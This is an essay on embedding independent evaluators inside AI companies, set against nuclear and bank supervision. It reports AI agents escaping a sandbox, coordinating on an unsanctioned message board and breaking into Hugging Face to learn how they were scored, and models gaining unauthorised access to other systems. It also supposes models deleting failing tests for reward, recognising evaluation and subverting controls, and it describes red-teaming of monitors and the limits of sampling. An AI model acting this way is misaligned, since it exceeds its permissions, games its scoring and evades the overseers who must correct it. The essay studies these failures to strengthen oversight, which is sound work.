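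Discretion also gives officials a choice that normally belongs to legislators. Daniel Tarullo, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, argues that before there were numerical rules on how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors in effect decided how much extra risk of bank failures to accept in return for more lending (Tarullo 2026). He argues that this decision is now built into the rules, and asks what is left for supervisors to judge. AI has no such rules, so its supervisors would decide how much danger the public should accept in return for better models.

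They could work on a measure in the meantime, though the nuclear industry took a long time to develop its own. Guerra and Khlaaf describe how the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 introduced methods for estimating the probability of core damage. The study relied on uncertain data about equipment and overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing, and the NRC moved away from it in 1979. The agency did not begin colour-coding its findings by risk until 2000.

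A regulator without a reliable estimate of the risk can still decide in advance what would justify stopping a company. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had a flawed estimate and no procedure for acting on it, and it ended up bargaining over the shutdown date. An AI regulator could set a rule, for example, that a developer must pause a training run if it has not fixed a known security hole within 30 days. The company would know the rule beforehand, and the regulator would have to explain any exception.

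## AI companies: independent evaluators working inside

In 2026, private researchers began doing part of the work that Wills and Bennett want government supervisors to do. These embedded evaluators are independent assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI models, sent the first one to Anthropic in March. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. By early December, OpenAI and one of the four, Apollo Research, were arguing in public about how much Apollo's staff could examine.

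### What a test from outside leaves out

Most outside evaluators test a model by sending it questions and tasks through a programming interface, often shortly before its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research organisation GovAI, argues that such tests reveal little about how a developer uses and oversees its own models. AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and test other models, often long before customers have access.

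Several serious incidents in the summer of 2026 happened at that stage. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cybersecurity tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

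Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Suppose a coding model learns to delete failing tests because this earns the same reward as fixing the program. An evaluator with the checkpoints can find out when the behaviour appeared, and one who can also read the training tasks and grading software can see what rewarded it. An evaluator with only the finished model may miss the behaviour if the model has learned to recognise when it is being evaluated.

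The danger from an AI agent also depends on what the company lets it do. A model that can do little harm in a chat window could do a great deal with access to the company's computing cluster. An evaluator inside the company can check which permissions agents have and which of their actions the monitoring software covers. The monitoring records show whether anyone read an alarm, how soon, and what they did about it. A developer could build a copy of these systems for remote evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the evaluators would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original. The developer would also have to keep updating the copy, because the real systems change constantly.

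Engineers often know which safeguards they would not rely on, and Charnock and colleagues think they may tell a visitor things they would not put in a formal document, perhaps including worries they have not raised with managers. This is a good reason for inspectors to work on site, but the paper also lists it among the reasons companies may hesitate to let them in.

Working on site can also protect secrets. A remote evaluator often needs passwords or keys that work over the internet, and a hacker could steal them. An evaluator on site can use the company's own computers in a locked room. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a similar way, with secured offices and read-only access to a bank's systems.

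METR also tried an arrangement that stopped short of working inside the companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole rather than one model, and designed the assessment so that it could be repeated periodically without waiting for a model release. Much of what METR learned about monitoring still came from the companies themselves, and testing the monitoring directly required someone working inside.

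### Three weeks at Anthropic

One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents to see what they would miss, a practice called red-teaming. The evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR thought at least one would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is direct evidence that evaluators benefit from working inside the company.

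The pilot was still very small. It covered only part of the monitoring, and a list of newly found flaws does not indicate how many remain. A second evaluator could help to estimate that, using a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one evaluator finds ten flaws and another, working independently, finds eight, four of which are also on the first evaluator's list. The newcomer has found 40% of the flaws on that list. If those eight flaws are also about 40% of all the flaws there are, the total is

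8 / 0.4 = 20.

Together the two evaluators have found 14, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because both are likely to find the easy ones. Even this rough estimate requires more than one evaluator.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Their staff worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

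This was close to the retrospective analysis that Shneiderman proposed in 2016, but the investigators had less access than people who examine a crashed aircraft. They could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. There were so many records that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They were, however, able to ask OpenAI how it had assembled the data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when they saw the limits of the first.

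Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators already inside a company could investigate the next incident faster. They would know the systems, and the lawyers would already have agreed on the terms. A faster investigation might also save the company money, since OpenAI said the break-in had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to the ongoing use of embedded evaluators. He described them as key to verifying that AI developers follow the safety practices they announce. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the idea publicly, though Charnock and colleagues describe Musk's and Nadella's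 statements as general support rather than commitments.

Six days after Altman's promise, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were among those who signed. The letter sets five conditions:

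1. Evaluators are independent. No AI company owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, which may publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board, and the company can ask only for limited redactions within a set time.
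4. The company may not retaliate, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that will survive an unwelcome report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

A nuclear inspector needs less protection from retaliation than an evaluator inside an AI company, because an unhappy plant owner cannot cut the inspector's salary. Admitting several organisations would make estimates like the one above possible only if two of them examined the same systems.

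OpenAI published its own expectations for outside assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas for them to work on and seven principles for them to follow, including allowing time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw, because reporting it before it is fixed could help an attacker, but it makes less sense for a finding that involves no secret, such as that nobody reads the alarms.

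### GovAI's seven questions

The GovAI paper, published on 21 September, sets out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator need to settle before they start, and recommends answers. It focuses on the risks from a company's own use of AI, but Charnock and colleagues also want embedded evaluators to examine other matters, such as how well a company protects its model weights.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
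|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, model alignment | All three, at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All of these, with the access of an employee who does similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | Targeted investigations after serious incidents and material changes, on top of the continuous work |
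| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Terms on all of these, agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and in time a government body if the others fail to act |

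Alignment here means that a model pursues the goals its developers intend. At every stage from training onwards, the evaluators would look for deception and for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

Under the recommendations, evaluators would receive any extra information they asked for unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. The developer would therefore have to justify withholding information, whereas an evaluator with a fixed list of permitted documents has to justify each addition. The developer would also publish a response to the findings, with a plan for carrying out any of the evaluators' recommendations it accepted and regular progress updates. The Boar's Head case shows what can happen when inspectors keep recording problems and nobody has to account for the pattern.

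Companies have reason to be wary of evaluators, who may overhear things valuable to a competitor and whose written records may end up in court. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, a company can avoid these risks by keeping evaluators out.

The paper suggests, as one remedy, that contracts could let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. This would probably do more harm than good. Suppose evaluators carry out ten assessments and find serious problems in four, and the companies withdraw from three of those four. The public would then read seven reports, six of them reassuring. The paper also suggests gentler protections, such as letting the developer check a draft for errors and publish a reply.

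### Testing a developer's claims

Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting AI models that secretly work against their developers, prefers to start from a developer's safety claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove these claims, much like the independent group that would argue against a safety case. Apollo also warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

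Its main concern is subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that align or control it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming found no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
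- If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would notice.

One clear example would disprove the claim about internal use, but the claim is very hard to verify by sampling. Suppose a company's agents complete ten million tasks in four months and attempt subversion in ten of them. Evaluators who read 100,000 of the records at random would have about a 90% chance of missing all ten. They therefore have to rely on monitoring software to pick out suspicious cases, and their confidence that a model never attempted subversion depends on how likely it is that an attempt would have been noticed.

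### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI named its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on Transluce's announcement and on the passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and discusses in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do the four claims about subversion hold? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
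| Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models | What do models' internals reveal about problems in a training run? | Model internals |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | Do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |

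In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the behaviour that scored well. METR may set its own priorities within the run it is examining and has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring afterwards.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people for four months. If they all worked full-time, that would be about 4,000 hours, more than three times as many as the NRC now spends on baseline inspections at a typical nuclear site in a year. METR's pilot at Anthropic took perhaps 120 hours. The agreements provide a lot of time, at least for Apollo. The argument since has been about what the evaluators are allowed to see and say.

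### Payment, redaction and unreleased models

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December. They take no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each staff member beforehand and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. The staff can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

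Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if these redactions affected its conclusions. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though its staff will have access to at least one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report. The committee can also hear disputes about access or redactions that Transluce's contact at OpenAI and the company's executives do not settle, and Transluce can approach it directly.

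Some of these terms are better than those outside testers had a year earlier. The sample contracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require OpenAI's written approval for any publication and make their own terms confidential. Transluce has now published its terms and promises to list which requests OpenAI refused. Readers can judge a reassuring report much better if they know what the evaluators asked for and did not get.

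The ban on publishing results about internal models is more serious, because dangers that arise before release are one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, the board committee would know but not the public. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased products secret, but it could protect that interest by delaying publication instead, or by letting evaluators describe the behaviour without describing the model.

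### What employees say

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this rule.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring program was off for a weekend. The engineer might be wrong, so it is reasonable for Apollo to check before publishing. It could ask OpenAI to attest to the gap or look for it in the monitoring records. But if those records are outside Apollo's scope and OpenAI declines to attest, readers will learn only that Apollo heard something it cannot repeat.

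OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's evaluators can talk to. If any other employee approaches them, OpenAI has to be brought in before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a concern about management is unlikely to continue on those terms. At nuclear plants, by contrast, inspectors routinely ask employees about safety.

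### Employee-like access

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI had by then fired Korbak and two other safety employees, and the three said they feared the company was retreating from embedded evaluation.

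Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had admitted evaluators voluntarily and, he thought, had chosen good ones. But he noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and left out Altman's stronger promise. Transluce agrees with the critics on the main point, stating in its announcement that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

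OpenAI replied that the evaluators get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. However, the AI Evaluator Forum's letter had been public for two months, and Transluce will document its working conditions using a standard from the same organisation, though nobody has to follow any standard.

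"Employee-like" access can have limits, since companies also restrict what their own employees can see. GovAI defines it more precisely as the access of an employee who does similar risk assessments, or of a senior alignment researcher. Transluce's and Apollo's terms fall short even of that, since a researcher who had to get approval before discussing work with a colleague would have trouble doing the job.

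### The dispute with Apollo

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

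OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access" OpenAI had intended to give, and said he was disappointed that Apollo had gone public while talks continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access offered was less than OpenAI had announced in November and not enough to assess the four claims, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

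OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into two stages, so Chen's word "initial" may mean that more access would follow. But if Meinke is right about the full scope, Apollo could at best check whether that part of the training rewarded subversion. It could not determine whether models attempted subversion while working for OpenAI's staff, because that evidence is in records of internal use.

The dispute also shows that the right to discuss working conditions has some force. Under the 2025 contracts, whose terms were confidential, Apollo might have had to keep quiet or leave. But Apollo cannot start a public argument over every document it requests, and OpenAI may hesitate to invite an evaluator that does.

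The same questions will apply to Anthropic's promise of an ongoing arrangement. In November METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its development of new models. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. If an outside evaluator can publish, it can therefore influence public debate without any power over the company.

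### Compared with a resident inspector

Charnock and colleagues cite the federal rule on nuclear inspectors as a precedent for embedding evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is the most fully described of its agreements, so it makes the clearest comparison.

| | NRC resident inspector | Transluce's evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Federal rule | Contract with the company |
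| Who chooses the inspector | The NRC | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval |
| Access | Equivalent to a regular employee's | Selected models, tests and documents, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |
| Unannounced checks | Employees may not warn colleagues | OpenAI knows who is coming and when |
| Power to stop operations | The NRC can order a shutdown | None in the published terms |
| Time on site | Up to seven years | Six weeks |
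| Public findings | Every three months | One report after redactions, on released models only |

The right of entry affects most of the other rows. A nuclear company that shut out its inspector would be breaking federal rules, whereas an AI company that did so might only be ending a pilot. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but developers will still choose their auditors.

Unannounced inspections may matter less at AI companies than at power stations, because a visit cannot affect transcripts and monitoring records that already exist, unless someone tampers with them. Evaluators get much of the benefit of arriving unannounced if they can choose any week from the past year to examine, but not if the company selects the records for them.

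Publication matters more for embedded evaluators because they have no power to stop anything. If a nuclear inspector's report came out late, the NRC could still order a repair. An embedded evaluator can only inform the board committee and the public, so a redaction that hides the evidence removes much of its influence. Giving a private organisation authority to halt a training run would create other problems, since nobody elected it and a mistake could cost the company a great deal. GovAI proposes referring serious unresolved concerns to a government body, whose officials would decide whether to halt the run if a law gave them the power.

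A specialist embedded in an AI company is more likely than a resident inspector to understand a warning sign, but the company may have excluded it from the evaluator's scope. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had access to the whole plant but did not recognise the signs of corrosion. METR's employee at Anthropic knew what to look for and found new flaws within three weeks.

### Private evaluators or government staff

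Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and that companies can host organisations like Apollo instead. The concern about expertise is serious because close supervision would need dozens of specialists. METR, Apollo and Transluce already employ such specialists and have tested models for years.

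Using private evaluators does not mean the company should decide what they examine. A law could require developers to admit evaluators from private organisations, and could let a public agency choose the evaluators, set their access and receive the full report. The agency would need enough experts of its own to tell a good evaluation from a poor one, but far fewer than it would need to do all the work itself.

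Private organisations are short of people too. Charnock and colleagues say that few organisations are qualified to do this work, and that they may have to take staff away from research and pre-release model testing. If a team of six covered each of GovAI's three areas at each of three companies, continuous assessment would occupy 54 people. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to bring more evaluators into the field over time.

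A company can capture an evaluator without paying it. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, but it hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment whose details are still open. An evaluator hoping to be invited back may hesitate to criticize the company harshly, just as auditors in Gujarat had to think about next year's contract. A public agency could remove that pressure by assigning the evaluators, because they would no longer depend on the company for an invitation.

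Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps a developer debug its training acts more as a consultant than an inspector.

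Cooling-off periods could help keep individual evaluators from being captured by the developer, depending on which jobs they rule out. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporarily barring evaluators from joining the developer's competitors, to protect its secrets. That would not stop an evaluator from going easy on the developer in the hope of a job there. To prevent that, the restrictions would have to cover the developer too, and a specialist who accepted both could be unable to work for any leading AI company until they expired.
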